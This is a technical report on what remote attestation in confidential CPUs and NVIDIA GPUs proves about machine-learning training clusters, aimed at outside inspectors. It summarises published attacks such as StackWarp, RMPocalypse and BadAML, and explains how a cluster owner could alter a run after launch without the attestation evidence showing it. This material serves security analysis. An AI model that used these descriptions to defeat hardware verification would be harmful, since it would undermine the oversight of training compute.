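# What Trusted Execution Environment Attestation Covers in Machine-Learning Accelerator Clusters

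## What does attestation prove, and what is a training cluster made of?

Remote attestation lets a processor send a distant party signed evidence of what the processor is and what software it has loaded. Cloud providers offer it as part of confidential computing, a set of hardware features that keep a customer's data away from the people who run the machines. The same evidence might also help non-customers, such as a regulator who wants to know what a company trained on its own hardware. Whether it would help depends on what one signed statement proves and how much of a training cluster such statements cover.

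Encryption protects data on disks and networks, but a processor has to work on unencrypted data. On an ordinary server, anyone who controls the operating system or the hypervisor (the software that runs several virtual machines on one computer) can read that data from memory during processing. Confidential computing tries to prevent this.

### Enclaves and confidential virtual machines

A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is a region of a processor that isolates code and data from the rest of the machine. The industry's definition, from the Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), is that a TEE offers "a level of assurance" that unauthorized parties, including the machine's administrators and owner, can neither view nor alter the data in use inside it, and cannot alter the code running there. The wording is cautious because the Consortium's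 stated aim is only to make an attack by the owner economically or logically unviable, and it concedes that nation states, among others, may weigh the costs differently.

A TEE need not support attestation. Arm's TrustZone does not let a remote user verify the code running inside, and for that reason ANSSI's *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from France's cybersecurity agency, leaves it out of account. Two designs remain:

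- An **enclave**, in Intel's SGX, is a protected part of a single program. The programmer splits the application in two and puts the sensitive half inside. Little code then needs trust, but the split takes work, and ANSSI counts the lack of support for GPUs among the limits that led to the development of the second design.
- A **confidential virtual machine** puts an entire virtual machine, operating system included, inside the TEE. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX work this way, and existing applications run in them without changes to their source code.

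ANSSI calls both designs "enclaves", but using the word in its narrower sense avoids confusion. In both designs, the processor encrypts what it writes to the memory chips and decrypts what it reads back, using keys that the host's software never receives.

The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for the protection to hold. For a TDX virtual machine, an older Intel white paper lists the CPU hardware, the TDX module (Intel's software layer between hypervisor and guest), some Intel-signed loader code and the component that signs reports. The hypervisor, the BIOS, the platform's administrator and all devices, whether built in or plugged in, are untrusted, and this includes GPUs. Intel (2025), a specification from September of that year, states that TDX has no specific mechanism for trusted input and output unless the platform adds an extension called TDX Connect. Without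 it, the software in the virtual machine must protect the traffic with its own cryptography. The guarantee therefore starts with the CPU and does not initially cover the GPU, which does nearly all the computation in training.

### One attestation, step by step

Suppose a company wants to train on rented hardware. Its training data is encrypted on the provider's disks, and the key is on a server that the company controls. That server will also be the verifier, the party that checks the evidence. (*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues for the Internet Engineering Task Force, separates the verifier from the "relying party" that acts on its verdict. Here one server does both jobs.) The rented machine uses SEV-SNP, as described in revision 1.57 of AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025).

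1. *Launch.* The host loads the virtual machine's initial contents into memory, and firmware on a security processor inside the AMD chip hashes them as they go in. A cryptographic hash is a short digest that changes if any bit of the input changes. When the launch ends, the firmware fixes the final digest. This is the measurement.
2. *Challenge.* The verifier sends a nonce, a random number that nobody could have predicted.
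3. *Request.* The virtual machine generates a fresh pair of keys, one public and one private, and asks the security processor for a report. AMD lets it put 512 bits of its own choosing into that report. It fills them with a hash of the nonce and its new public key.
4. *Signature.* The security processor signs the whole: measurement, launch policy, firmware version and the 512 bits. The signing key derives from a secret unique to that chip and from the firmware version.
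5. *Certificate chain.* The verifier needs grounds for believing that this key belongs to a real AMD chip. Edgeless Systems' *AMD SEV-SNP attestation* gives the chain: AMD's root certificate signs an intermediate one, the intermediate signs a certificate for the chip's key, and the chip's key signs the report. The verifier can hold the upper two in advance and fetch the third from AMD.
6. *Revocation.* The verifier rejects the report if the manufacturer has withdrawn any key in the chain. The Confidential Computing Consortium treats this as a required property of any attestation scheme, since a compromised key would otherwise go on producing acceptable signatures indefinitely.
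7. *Appraisal.* The verifier recomputes the 512 bits to confirm its own nonce. It compares the measurement with a reference value, the digest it expects from a known build. It also checks the launch policy, which among other things records whether the host may debug the virtual machine.
8. *Release.* Only now does the verifier encrypt the data key to the virtual machine's public key and send it.

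The last step matters because the virtual machine's image is not encrypted before it starts, so the host could read any secret stored in it, as ANSSI points out. The machine must therefore receive its secrets only after it has started and passed the check. Birkholz and colleagues describe the same pattern for machine-learning models, in which a manufacturer's service releases a model, or the key to an encrypted copy, once the receiving device has passed.

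Intel's version adds a stage at step 4. The TDX module produces a report that only the same machine can check. An SGX enclave called the Quoting Enclave checks this report and signs a "quote" that other machines can verify. A TDX virtual machine therefore relies on the older SGX for its signature. Intel also runs a verification service that compares the evidence with reference values under rules the customer writes.

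In AMD's scheme, a cloud provider that enrols with AMD can load a different signing key, derived from a seed that AMD keeps for that provider, and can restrict its guests to that key. A signature made with this key still shows that AMD endorses the key, but it no longer identifies a single chip, which matters to anyone who wants to count chips.

### What a valid report proves

AMD claims only that the signature proves the 512 bits came from the virtual machine whose identity the report describes. With the certificate chain and the reference value, a verifier can also establish that a genuine AMD chip running a stated firmware version launched the virtual machine, that the machine's initial contents matched a known build, and that it requested the report after the verifier chose the nonce.

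All of this assumes that the signing key has not leaked. ANSSI notes that keys have leaked through hardware attacks and weak cryptography. It also warns against stopping at step 6. Confirming that a TEE is genuine without checking the measurement shows only that a genuine TEE exists somewhere, not that the program of interest is running in it.

Attestation does not prove that the software is correct. A training program with an exploitable bug produces the same measurement on every launch, and the verifier accepts it each time. *C8s* (Asad, McClurg and Andrade, 2026), a design for attested clusters from the company Confidential.ai, states that the hardware protects the execution environment, while the application's developers are responsible for its logic.

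Attestation also does not prove that the software is unchanged since launch. Suppose the virtual machine started on 1 September and the verifier sends its nonce on the 20th. The signature is fresh, but the launch measurement it covers is nineteen days old. Birkholz and colleagues note that a claim may be much older than the signature over it, and that the state of the machine may change immediately after the report. ANSSI adds that the virtual machine can take on further memory pages after launch, and that their contents never enter the launch measurement.

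The usual fix is a chain of checks in which the measured initial code checks the next piece before running it, that piece checks the one after, and each step may record what it found. Intel provides run-time measurement registers for these records. But software in the virtual machine controls what is written there, so later entries are only as trustworthy as the code that ran before them. In October 2025 ANSSI judged that no cloud offering of confidential virtual machines let a customer audit the whole chain, partly because the provider often supplies the first firmware and does not publish it. A verifier can then confirm that the firmware has not changed since an earlier measurement without knowing what it does.

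Third, a matching measurement does not show that the machine is doing only what its owner says, though for training this may be the most tempting inference to draw. The same training program, with the same hash, can train on licensed or stolen text, for a day or for three months. The report is identical in each case unless something inside the TEE also measures the dataset and the settings.

### The parts of the cluster

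The discussion so far has covered one virtual machine, but training a large model requires many. The example used here is a cluster of 128 servers with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs each, 1,024 GPUs in all, training one model of 70 billion parameters.

A common training recipe needs about 16 bytes per parameter for the weights, the gradients (the corrections computed at each step) and the optimizer's running averages, or 1.12 terabytes for the whole model. One B200 has 183 gigabytes of usable memory (Asad and Grunseid, 2026, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*), so the model is too big for one GPU but fits across the eight in a server. The cluster can hold 128 copies, one per server. Each copy trains on different data, and the servers average their gradients after every step to keep the copies identical.

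| Part | What passes through it during the run |
|---|---|
| CPU | The operating system, the loading of data, and the program that tells the GPUs what to do |
| DRAM (the server's main memory) | Training data on its way in, saved copies of the model on their way out, encryption keys |
| GPU and its on-package memory | Weights, gradients, optimizer state and the intermediate results of each step |
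| PCI Express (the link between CPU and devices) | Data and starting weights going to the GPU, results coming back, and the commands that start each GPU operation |
| NVLink and NVSwitch | Partial results that the eight GPUs of one server exchange many times within a step |
| Network cards and switches | Gradients moving between the 128 servers |
| Storage | The dataset, the program's image and the checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model's state |
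| Management controller (a small separate computer on the server's board) | Power commands, firmware updates and remote-console traffic; no training data in normal use |
| Scheduler | Instructions about which program starts on which server, and with which settings |

Servers send far more data than the scheduler does. At two bytes per gradient, one copy of the gradients takes 140 gigabytes. The standard ring method of averaging has each server transmit nearly twice that, about 280 gigabytes per step. The scheduler may send only a few kilobytes in total, but that data determines what runs.

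Asad and Grunseid, who also work for Confidential.ai, measured some of these flows by running the same jobs with and without protection on a server with eight B200s, an Intel host under TDX and NVIDIA driver 595.71.05. Protection increased the time to start a single GPU operation from 3.45 to 15.7 microseconds, because the commands now cross an encrypted channel. It slowed training on all eight GPUs by 10 to 13 percent, which they attribute entirely to encrypted traffic between the GPUs. They measured only performance and assumed that the security guarantee holds. They tested only one server, so their results don't cover the gradient traffic among the example's 128 servers.

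Asad and colleagues propose that attestation can cover a component only if it meets three conditions: someone can compute a digest of its software, it runs in a TEE, and a chain of verification leads from the hardware to its identity. Network equipment, storage services and the scheduler of a managed cloud cluster fail at least the second condition. Asad and colleagues' design relies on these parts to keep the cluster running, but not for secrecy or integrity. Data crosses them only in encrypted form, and each server checks for itself whether it may run a program that the scheduler sends.

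The parts that pass the test produce separate evidence that does not add up to a single statement. If each server runs one confidential virtual machine with all eight GPUs attached, a full set of evidence consists of 128 CPU reports and 1,024 GPU reports, because each GPU has its own keys and certificate. Birkholz and colleagues model this kind of system as a composite device. Their example is a large network router in which one main slot collects the other slots' evidence and adds its own evidence about how the whole fits together. That added evidence matters because 1,152 valid signatures do not establish that the devices were connected to one another or that they worked on the same job.

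### Who is asking

How much of this matters depends on who wants the evidence, and from whom. The vendors had in mind a tenant who rents machines from an operator. The tenant chose the software, so it can easily know the right measurement, at least for its own part of the stack. The tenant also holds the key that the operator's machine needs to decrypt the data, and can withhold it if the report looks wrong. The main adversary is ANSSI's "malicious admin", a person with full control of the host's software. An operator that tampers with the hardware is harder to defend against, and the vendors exclude physical attacks from their threat models.

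Suppose a hospital group has patient scans and a developer has a model to train on them. Asad and colleagues observe that contracts are now the main thing keeping such parties out of each other's assets. With attestation, each party can release its own key only to a virtual machine that both have approved. But the developer's program will read the scans unencrypted, so the hospital needs to know what the program does as well as whose it is. That means reading the source code and rebuilding it to check that the hash matches, or paying someone to do so. The trained weights also leave the protected environment and go to the developer, along with whatever the model has memorized. Attestation doesn't limit what the weights contain, so the two parties have to settle that in the code they approve.

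An outside inspector who checks a cluster's owner is in a weaker position than either. The inspector usually has no key to withhold, and the cluster can train without one. The owner chooses the software, holds the machines and can work on them for as long as it likes. The owner may also keep its code or weights secret from the inspector, who is then left with the hash of an unreadable program. The inspector wants integrity and completeness, meaning that the run was as declared and that no undeclared run took place. In the example, the owner could hand over all 1,152 genuine reports while a second set of 1,024 GPUs in the next hall submitted none.

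ANSSI sorts attackers into tenants, administrators, people with physical access, and the manufacturer or anyone able to coerce it. A cluster's owner has physical access, and if it is a state with leverage over the chip's maker, it may also belong to the last group. Birkholz and colleagues note that physical possession makes a number of attacks possible, so a verifier may reasonably trust a device on its own premises and distrust one that belongs to someone else, which is the case for every device the inspector has to judge.

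## What do SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP leave outside their threat models?

A cluster's owner controls the host software and can open the servers. In their threat models, Intel and AMD state which attacks by such an owner they claim to protect against and which they exclude. A vendor normally fixes a flaw that breaks one of its claims but may decline to fix others.

All three CPU designs assume a hostile host. *Intel SGX Explained* (Costan and Devadas) describes SGX as protection on a computer whose kernel and hypervisor may both be malicious. AMD's white paper on SEV-SNP (2020) assumes that the BIOS, hypervisor, device drivers and PCI devices are all malicious and may conspire with one another. AMD's earlier SEV and SEV-ES assumed a "benign but vulnerable" hypervisor, meaning one that has bugs but is not malicious. An outside inspector could not rely on that assumption, because the hypervisor belongs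 to the party under inspection.

Intel makes its claims in several documents. Its TDX white paper covers the host and its devices. *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram et al., 2021) explains how Intel adapted SGX to servers with more than one processor. An Intel technical paper revised in April 2026 describes what memory protection under SGX and TDX does and does not achieve.

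In the table, "covered" means the vendor claims protection against the threat, "partly covered" means the claim has a stated gap, and "excluded" means the vendor makes no claim. The SGX column describes the server version, on third-generation Xeon Scalable processors and later.

| Threat | SGX | TDX | SEV-SNP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious hypervisor | Covered, per Costan and Devadas | Covered, per Intel's TDX white paper | Covered, per AMD |
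| Malicious firmware | Partly covered: trusted firmware must check the memory layout at boot, per Johnson and colleagues | Partly covered: BIOS untrusted, Intel's signed modules trusted, per Intel's TDX white paper | Partly covered: BIOS untrusted, the secure processor's firmware trusted, per AMD |
| Software that reads DRAM contents | Covered, per Intel's memory paper | Covered, per Intel's memory paper | Partly covered: the hypervisor can read ciphertext, per AMD |
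| DRAM replay | Partly covered: software replay only, per Intel's memory paper | Partly covered: software replay only, per Intel's memory paper | Partly covered: software replay only, per AMD |
| Malicious peripheral device | Covered: ordinary reads return a fixed value, per Johnson and colleagues | Covered: the CPU aborts device access under a private key, per Intel's TDX white paper | Covered, per AMD |
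| Side channels | Excluded: a matter for the software, per Intel's memory paper | Partly covered: a barrier for branch prediction, per Intel's TDX white paper; no protection from cache timing, per Intel's memory paper | Partly covered: optional branch-predictor protection, nothing for cache timing or access patterns, per AMD |
| Denial of service | Excluded: no availability claim, per Johnson and colleagues | Excluded, per Intel's TDX white paper | Excluded for the guest, per AMD |
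| Physical attack | Partly covered: only where the attacker sees the ciphertext once, per Intel's memory paper | Partly covered: the same, plus some tampering in one mode, per Intel's memory paper | Partly covered: cold boot, but not a live memory bus, per AMD |

"Covered" in the devices row means that a malicious device should be unable to read or change the protected memory, not that the protection extends to the device. Johnson and colleagues do not explicitly discuss devices, so the SGX entry is an inference from their rule that any ordinary read of enclave memory returns a fixed value.

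All three threat models treat the server maker's BIOS as untrusted but rely on the CPU vendor's own code, which outsiders cannot always check. For example, when Google reviewed the security of TDX 1.5, its reviewers had no access to the source of MCHECK, the Intel component that checks the platform's configuration before TDX starts.

Denial of service is outside these threat models. The hypervisor decides when each virtual machine runs, so it can refuse to run one, and a cloud provider needs that power to keep control of its machines. If the operator of the example cluster stops one virtual machine, the whole run stalls because the other servers wait for its gradients, but none of the tenant's secrets are exposed.

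A side channel lets an attacker infer a secret from its effects, such as the time a memory access takes. Intel and AMD expect developers to write sensitive software so that its timing reveals little. Intel concedes that its hardware defence against host interference with protected memory through the caches worsens the problem, because it also lets the host observe memory accesses more precisely, down to a single 64-byte cache line. AMD also doesn't protect against fingerprinting, in which the host watches memory accesses and performance counters to work out which program a guest is running. AMD's reason is that the data are typically more sensitive than the code, but this may not be true for a developer whose training method is secret. Google's review of TDX excluded leaks of memory-access patterns, so it provides no evidence that TDX prevents them.

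Side channels are less of a threat to an inspector than to a tenant, unless they leak a key that signs evidence. The cluster's owner already knows its own data, so memory integrity matters more to the inspector than memory secrecy.

### Why server processors have no integrity tree

Encryption hides the contents of memory but does not by itself prevent replay attacks, in which someone copies the ciphertext at one memory location and later writes the old copy back. The old copy decrypts correctly because the processor produced it. If a training program keeps a count of the batches it has logged, for example, an attacker could use replay to return the count to an earlier value, and the program would continue from there.

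The first SGX processors used a tree of counters to prevent attackers from replaying old memory contents. Each write to a protected line of memory advanced that line's counter, and a check value tied the data to the current count. The counters were also stored in memory, so further levels of counters protected them, ending in a few counters kept on the chip. If an attacker replayed an old line or counter, it no longer matched the counter protecting it.

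The tree took up space and bandwidth, since the processor might have to fetch several levels of it to check one line. Johnson and colleagues describe extending it either by adding counters on the chip, which enlarges the protected memory only in proportion, or by adding a level, which multiplies that memory by eight but requires another fetch. Intel gives 256 megabytes as the earlier limit and 512 gigabytes per processor as the new one, or a terabyte on a two-processor server. Reaching the new per-processor limit, 2,048 times the old one, would have taken four more levels. The weights of the example's 70-billion-parameter model take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, over 500 times the old limit.

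Intel dropped the integrity tree from server SGX, which encrypts memory with AES-XTS, a standard cipher mode. The remaining overhead is a small delay on each memory access. Johnson and colleagues compare the two designs and report that server SGX keeps the same protection against software attacks but loses integrity and anti-replay protection against hardware attacks.

Without the integrity tree, server SGX also needed a new way to protect enclaves from software attacks. Memory systems sometimes map two addresses to the same physical location, and a malicious host could use such an alias to write into an enclave from outside. The tree would have exposed the change at the next read. The server design instead uses one spare bit in each line's error-correction data to record whether SGX made the last write. An ordinary read of an SGX line returns a fixed value. If SGX reads a line that something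 else has written, the hardware treats this as an attack and disables SGX. No hardware check can catch two aliases that both lie inside the protected region, so trusted firmware searches for them once, at boot.

TDX has a similar design, with an ownership bit for each line and a table in which Intel's TDX module records which guest each page belongs to. AMD's design, which also has no tree, requires that a virtual machine reading a private page get either the value it last wrote or an error. It enforces this with a Reverse Map Table, which has one entry for every 4-kilobyte page that guests may use. The entry records the page's owner and the guest address where the page belongs, and the processor blocks writes from anyone else. The hypervisor still assigns the pages, but a guest must validate each one with an instruction that only the guest can run. This keeps the hypervisor from swapping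 one page for another unnoticed.

All these checks take place inside the processor, so someone who changes the contents of the memory chips from outside bypasses them. This is why every column lists replay as only partly covered.

Newer Intel processors can restore some of the protection the tree gave. In "cryptographic integrity" mode, each line carries a 28-bit message authentication code, a short keyed digest that the processor checks on every read. The code covers the ciphertext, the address and the ownership bit, but no counter. An old line with its old code therefore passes the check at the same address, and Intel's memory paper lists physical replay as unprotected even in this mode. The alternative, "logical integrity" mode, has only the ownership bit and does not protect integrity against physical attack. Intel's older TDX white paper claims some defence against attackers who modify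 or move memory contents through the DRAM interface. That claim holds at most for the cryptographic mode, so a verifier would need to know which mode a server runs.

Protection also differs between processor generations. Intel lists the cryptographic mode for fifth-generation Xeon processors and for Xeon 6 with P-cores. Gramine, an open-source project for running ordinary programs under SGX, says that the fourth generation already had a 28-bit integrity code and that the third had no integrity protection. The code takes up space that would otherwise be used for error correction, which makes the memory less reliable. An operator of 128 servers may leave the mode off for that reason alone.

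The link between two processors on one board is better protected than the memory. Johnson and colleagues describe encrypting SGX traffic on this link, with counter-based integrity and replay protection. Counters add little overhead there because the two ends only need to keep their counters in sync, whereas memory needs a counter for every line.

### What two writes to one address reveal

Without counters, the ciphertext depends only on the key, the address and the plaintext, which can be written C = E(K, A, P). The processor encrypts memory in 16-byte blocks, four to a cache line. As long as the key stays the same, the same value at the same address always gives the same ciphertext.

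Suppose a program uses one 16-byte block at address A to record the number of the dataset it is reading. The program writes 7, and the processor sends the ciphertext C₁ to memory. Ten minutes later, the program writes to that block again.

- If the new value is also 7, memory receives C₁ a second time.
- If the new value is 9, memory receives a different ciphertext, C₂.

An observer without the key can now tell whether the program has moved to another dataset. If the observer also learns from a log, or guesses correctly, that the first value was 7, then C₁ stands for 7 at that address until the key changes. Over time, the observer can build a dictionary that matches the block's ciphertexts to their values. This works best on data with few possible values, such as flags, small counters and single steps of a cryptographic calculation, because those values are likely to recur, while a block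 of 16 random bytes may never repeat.

The encryption formula includes the address so that equal values encrypt differently at different addresses, which AMD's white paper lists as a design goal. This prevents an observer from matching values across locations, but not from seeing when a value repeats at the same location. Hiding those repeats would require another input that changes with each write. The processor would have to store that input for every line and protect it from replay, as the integrity tree did.

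Software can supply the variation. Intel suggests mixing random values into sensitive blocks, but warns that doing so only once merely enlarges the dictionary, so the values have to change with every write. The program also needs extra space to store them. Few programmers would do this for a whole training program, but it is practical for the few routines that handle keys.

How much the weakness matters depends on who can see the ciphertext. On Intel's processors, host software that tries to read a guest's private memory gets a fixed pattern, so seeing the ciphertext requires physical access to the memory. AMD's 2020 design does not check the hypervisor's reads against the Reverse Map Table, on the grounds that encryption already protects the data, so the hypervisor can collect ciphertexts without touching the hardware. In *StackWarp*, Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues list such attacks as unmitigated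 by AMD and note that guest software can defend against them. An interposer on the memory bus can collect ciphertexts on both vendors' processors, and both vendors treat such devices as out of scope.

### Why a GPU starts outside the boundary

TDX and SEV-SNP both treat peripheral devices as untrusted, and the hardware keeps them out of private memory. Devices normally read and write main memory without involving the CPU in each transfer. Under TDX, the processor aborts such a transfer if it uses a guest's private key, and returns a fixed pattern if the device tries to read private memory with any other key. Under SEV-SNP, the unit that translates addresses for devices checks the Reverse Map Table, so a device cannot write to a guest's private page. A device that reads one gets only ciphertext.

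These rules apply to a GPU just as they do to a network card or a disk. They are reasonable because the host's owner chooses the devices, can replace them and can load firmware onto them, so a card that identifies itself as a B200 might be something else.

A virtual machine still has to communicate, so both designs let it mark some of its memory as shared. One bit in the guest's address decides whether a page is private or shared. For a batch of training data, the sequence runs as follows:

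1. The virtual machine reads encrypted data from disk through a shared page.
2. It copies the data into private memory and decrypts them there.
3. To pass the batch to the GPU, it must put the batch back into a shared page, because the GPU cannot reach the private one.
4. The host can read that shared page. The virtual machine therefore has to encrypt the batch again, under a key that the GPU holds and the host does not.

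The CPU's protection does not help with the fourth step, because the virtual machine must first establish that a genuine GPU in a safe configuration holds the other copy of the key, and no CPU report contains that information. TDISP, a newer standard, can let a device access private memory directly, but the device must still identify itself first.

Data that a guest virtual machine receives through shared memory may come from a malicious host, and AMD makes the guest responsible for protecting its own interfaces. It also recommends full-disk encryption, since SEV-SNP protects only data in use. Intel's TDX processors go a little further by raising a fault if a guest tries to execute code from shared memory, so the host cannot simply place a program there for the guest to run.

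### Attacks on protections that the vendors do claim

A threat model's exclusions let customers know in advance which attacks the vendor will not defend against. When someone with access to the motherboard broke SEV-SNP by making memory addresses overlap, AMD announced no fix in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* because the attack lay outside its published threat model. Since 2024, researchers have also found several attacks that need only control of the hypervisor, even though SEV-SNP is designed to stop an attacker with that control.

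Google reported one of the most serious flaws, CVE-2024-56161. Microcode is low-level code that controls how a processor carries out some of its instructions. An attacker who could load malicious microcode could remove SEV's protection from a confidential guest. AMD rated the flaw high in severity and released microcode that prevents such loading. Some platforms also needed new SEV firmware, because without it neither a guest nor a remote party could verify through attestation that the operator had installed the fix.

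RMPocalypse, an attack published by ETH Zurich researchers in October 2025, targets the Reverse Map Table, which guards memory against the hypervisor. AMD's secure processor sets it up, and SecurityWeek's *RMPocalypse* describes how the ordinary processor cores could control parts of the table's initial state during setup. According to The Hacker News (2025), the researchers could tamper with confidential virtual machines at will and extract all their secrets, with a 100 percent success rate. They also showed that one corrupted entry was enough to forge attestation. AMD describes the flaw more cautiously, as a race condition that may cause a guest to lose memory integrity, with a severity score of 5.9 out of 10.

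Most software attacks change what a virtual machine does after it has produced an accurate attestation report. RMPocalypse is particularly serious for verifiers because it could also make the report itself false, and a remote party has little other evidence to rely on.

StackWarp followed in January 2026. Many processor cores run two threads at once, and the threads share parts of the core. Zhang and colleagues, at the CISPA research centre in Germany, found an undocumented setting that let a hypervisor on one thread shift the stack pointer of an SEV-SNP guest on the other. A program uses the stack pointer to find its temporary data and the place in the code to return to. By moving it at the right moment, the researchers made guests return to the wrong place or use the wrong data, without reading the guests' memory.

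On fully patched machines with Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors, they recovered an RSA private key from a single faulty signature, logged in over SSH without the password, bypassed *sudo*'s password check, and ran code of their choosing in the guest's kernel. The last of these would be the most useful to the owner of a training cluster, who could then change the training program's data or settings after launch, and the launch measurement would still match.

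AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* lists microcode and firmware that fix the flaw. AMD scored it 3.2 (low) on the older version of the severity scale and 4.6 (medium) on the newer one, while the researchers say it fully breaks integrity. Such scores are meant for comparing flaws across all kinds of systems, and they reflect how much access an attacker needs. Most computer users are unlikely to face an attacker who already controls the hypervisor, but confidential computing is designed to protect against one. A verifier that ignored bulletins with low scores would have missed this flaw.

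These three cases concern AMD, but they are weak evidence that TDX is safer. A design can have fewer published breaks because it has fewer flaws or because fewer people have looked for them.

### Patch levels in the attestation report

A fix helps a remote verifier only if the report shows whether the operator has installed it. Intel gives each component of TDX's trusted computing base a security version number and includes these numbers in the report. A platform counts as up to date when every number reaches the threshold published by the component's author. After a security update, Intel's process also creates a new attestation key to reflect the new version.

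AMD's attestation report lists separate version numbers for parts of the trusted base, including the microcode and the SEV-SNP firmware. AMD's bulletins give the minimum versions that a verifier should accept. The table lists these minimums in hexadecimal, combining the StackWarp bulletin with AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026). The second bulletin describes a missing check in the secure processor's firmware that could let an administrator redirect device traffic and harm a guest's integrity.

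| AMD EPYC processor | Microcode version that fixes StackWarp | SEV-SNP firmware version that fixes the routing flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 7003 series | DE (Milan), 47 (Milan-X) | 1D, with "mitigation bit = 4" |
| 9004 series | 56 (Genoa), 51 (Genoa-X), 1B (Bergamo) | 1C |
| 9005 series | 51 (Turin), 4E (Turin Dense) | 5 |

No single minimum version works for a mixed cluster. Microcode version 50 protects a Turin Dense processor from StackWarp but leaves an ordinary Turin vulnerable, so the verifier must check the exact processor model as well as the version. On the 7003 series, confirming the routing fix requires checking both the version and the mitigation bit. An unpatched machine still produces a report with a valid signature, so the verifier will accept the machine unless its rules include the right minimum version.

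AMD published the StackWarp bulletin on 15 January 2026 but did not add the minimum values for attestation until 27 February. For those six weeks, customers could find out from the bulletin which update to install, but not which minimum value to demand from a cloud provider.

Some weaknesses are not tied to a version number. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, describes a 2025 attack called BadAML. A host normally gives each virtual machine tables that describe its hardware. These tables can contain small programs, which the guest's kernel runs with access to all of the guest's memory, including private pages. The host can therefore insert code into the guest without exploiting a processor fault. TDX's standard guest firmware can measure the tables into a run-time register, but the verifier then needs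 reference values for them, and the post reports that Google's cloud publishes none. The remedy is a complete measurement, which a microcode update cannot provide.

The StackWarp disclosure also shows how evidence can lose value after the event. Zhang and colleagues told AMD of the flaw on 24 March 2025. AMD released the separate microcode fix on 14 July, and the flaw became public in January 2026. Suppose a training run ended in May 2025 on servers with every available update. Its reports would have met every published minimum, but the servers' owner could have altered the run if it had known of the flaw. In 2026, a verifier that had kept the full reports, with their version numbers, could identify which runs had been exposed, but one that had stored only the word "passed" could not.

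## How does a GPU prove what it is, and what does its report leave out?

A confidential virtual machine must not trust a GPU until it has evidence that the card is genuine, runs acceptable firmware and blocks the host from accessing its memory. NVIDIA's H100, from the Hopper generation, was the first commercial GPU to supply this evidence. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) dates early access to July 2023 and general release to February 2024. The Blackwell generation, which includes the example cluster's B200s, also supplies this evidence.

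NVIDIA calls the GPU's protected state confidential computing mode. The setting is stored in a memory chip on the card, and the host's operator can change it with a command or through the server's management controller. The change takes effect at the next reset. The operator can also load different firmware onto the card or move it from one virtual machine to another. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) lists all of these among the powers of the attacker NVIDIA had in mind. A tenant therefore needs a signed statement from the GPU about its own mode and firmware.

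### From the fused key to the first program

Three small processors inside the GPU handle much of its security. The Foundation Security Processor starts first and checks the firmware of the GPU System Processor, which manages the GPU and communicates with NVIDIA's driver. The third, SEC2, exists specifically for confidential mode; it handles signed commands and erases memory. Separate copy engines move data in and out of the GPU and encrypt or decrypt it on the way.

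On an H100, the sequence from manufacture to the first computation runs as follows.

1. *Device key.* NVIDIA burns a unique identity key into fuses on the chip. Nobody can rewrite the fuses, and only a security processor inside the GPU can read the key.
2. *Secure boot.* The Foundation Security Processor starts from code fixed in the chip. On some boards, a separate controller made by Microchip also checks its firmware. The driver, which runs in the virtual machine, then sends over the GPU System Processor's firmware with a hash and a signature. The Foundation Security Processor launches that firmware only if NVIDIA signed it. The GPU System Processor then checks and starts SEC2.
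3. *Session.* The driver and the GPU System Processor open a session under SPDM, a standard protocol for authenticating devices and agreeing on keys. They use a Diffie-Hellman exchange, which gives both ends a shared secret that an eavesdropper cannot compute, even one that reads every message. The exchange alone does not show who is at the other end, so the virtual machine still needs the steps below.
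4. *Attestation key.* The GPU derives the key that signs its reports from the fused secret and from measurements of its firmware. If the measured firmware changes, so does the key.
5. *Certificate chain.* The GPU supplies a chain of five certificates that leads from the attestation key to NVIDIA's root certificate, and the verifier checks each signature.
6. *Revocation.* The verifier asks an online NVIDIA service whether the company has withdrawn any of the certificates.
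7. *Report.* The GPU returns a signed report with 64 measurement records, which cover its firmware and its security settings.
8. *Comparison.* The verifier compares the records with reference values that NVIDIA has published and signed.
9. *Release.* Software in the virtual machine marks the GPU as ready. Only then can programs written for CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for general computation on GPUs, run on it.

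The keys for all later traffic derive from the SPDM session's secret. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) count 44 such keys in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*. Twelve protect exchanges with the GPU System Processor and SEC2. The other 32 belong to eight copy engines. Each engine has four keys because it uses separate keys for the kernel and ordinary programs, and for each direction of traffic.

Secure boot isn't enough on its own, because it only blocks firmware that NVIDIA didn't sign. NVIDIA also signed older versions that turned out to have flaws, so the verifier still has to check the report for outdated firmware. Secure boot also doesn't show whether confidential mode is on, since the GPU runs NVIDIA-signed firmware either way.

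According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, the hardware prevents any change to the firmware between loading and the next reset. If this is right, a GPU's firmware measurement stays accurate longer than a virtual machine's launch measurement. A verifier looking at a report from the first day of a month-long run would then mainly need to know whether the GPU had been reset since.

The release step was designed for tenants, who have every reason to check the report before marking the GPU as ready. NVIDIA's verification software does this by default. But marking the GPU as ready takes only one command inside the virtual machine, as Gu and colleagues show. If the cluster's owner also controls the virtual machine, a working GPU doesn't assure an inspector that anyone has checked its report, so the inspector needs the report itself.

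### NVIDIA supplies the reference values

NVIDIA calls its lists of expected measurements reference integrity manifests. It signs one for every version of the VBIOS, the firmware stored on the card, and another for every version of the driver. There are two because NVIDIA releases the VBIOS and the driver separately, and the driver package includes part of the GPU's firmware. The verifier uses identifiers in the report to find the right pair.

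A tenant can run NVIDIA's open-source verifier inside its virtual machine or send the report to a verification service that NVIDIA hosts. A tenant that runs the verifier locally can read its code and change its rules, but still depends on NVIDIA's servers for the manifests and the revocation status.

NVIDIA makes the chip, certifies its key, writes and signs its firmware, publishes the firmware's expected measurements, and decides which certificates to revoke. A tenant can work out the expected measurement of its own virtual machine image but not of the GPU's firmware, which NVIDIA distributes as compiled binaries. As with a cloud provider's unpublished firmware, a match shows which version the GPU loaded but not what that version does.

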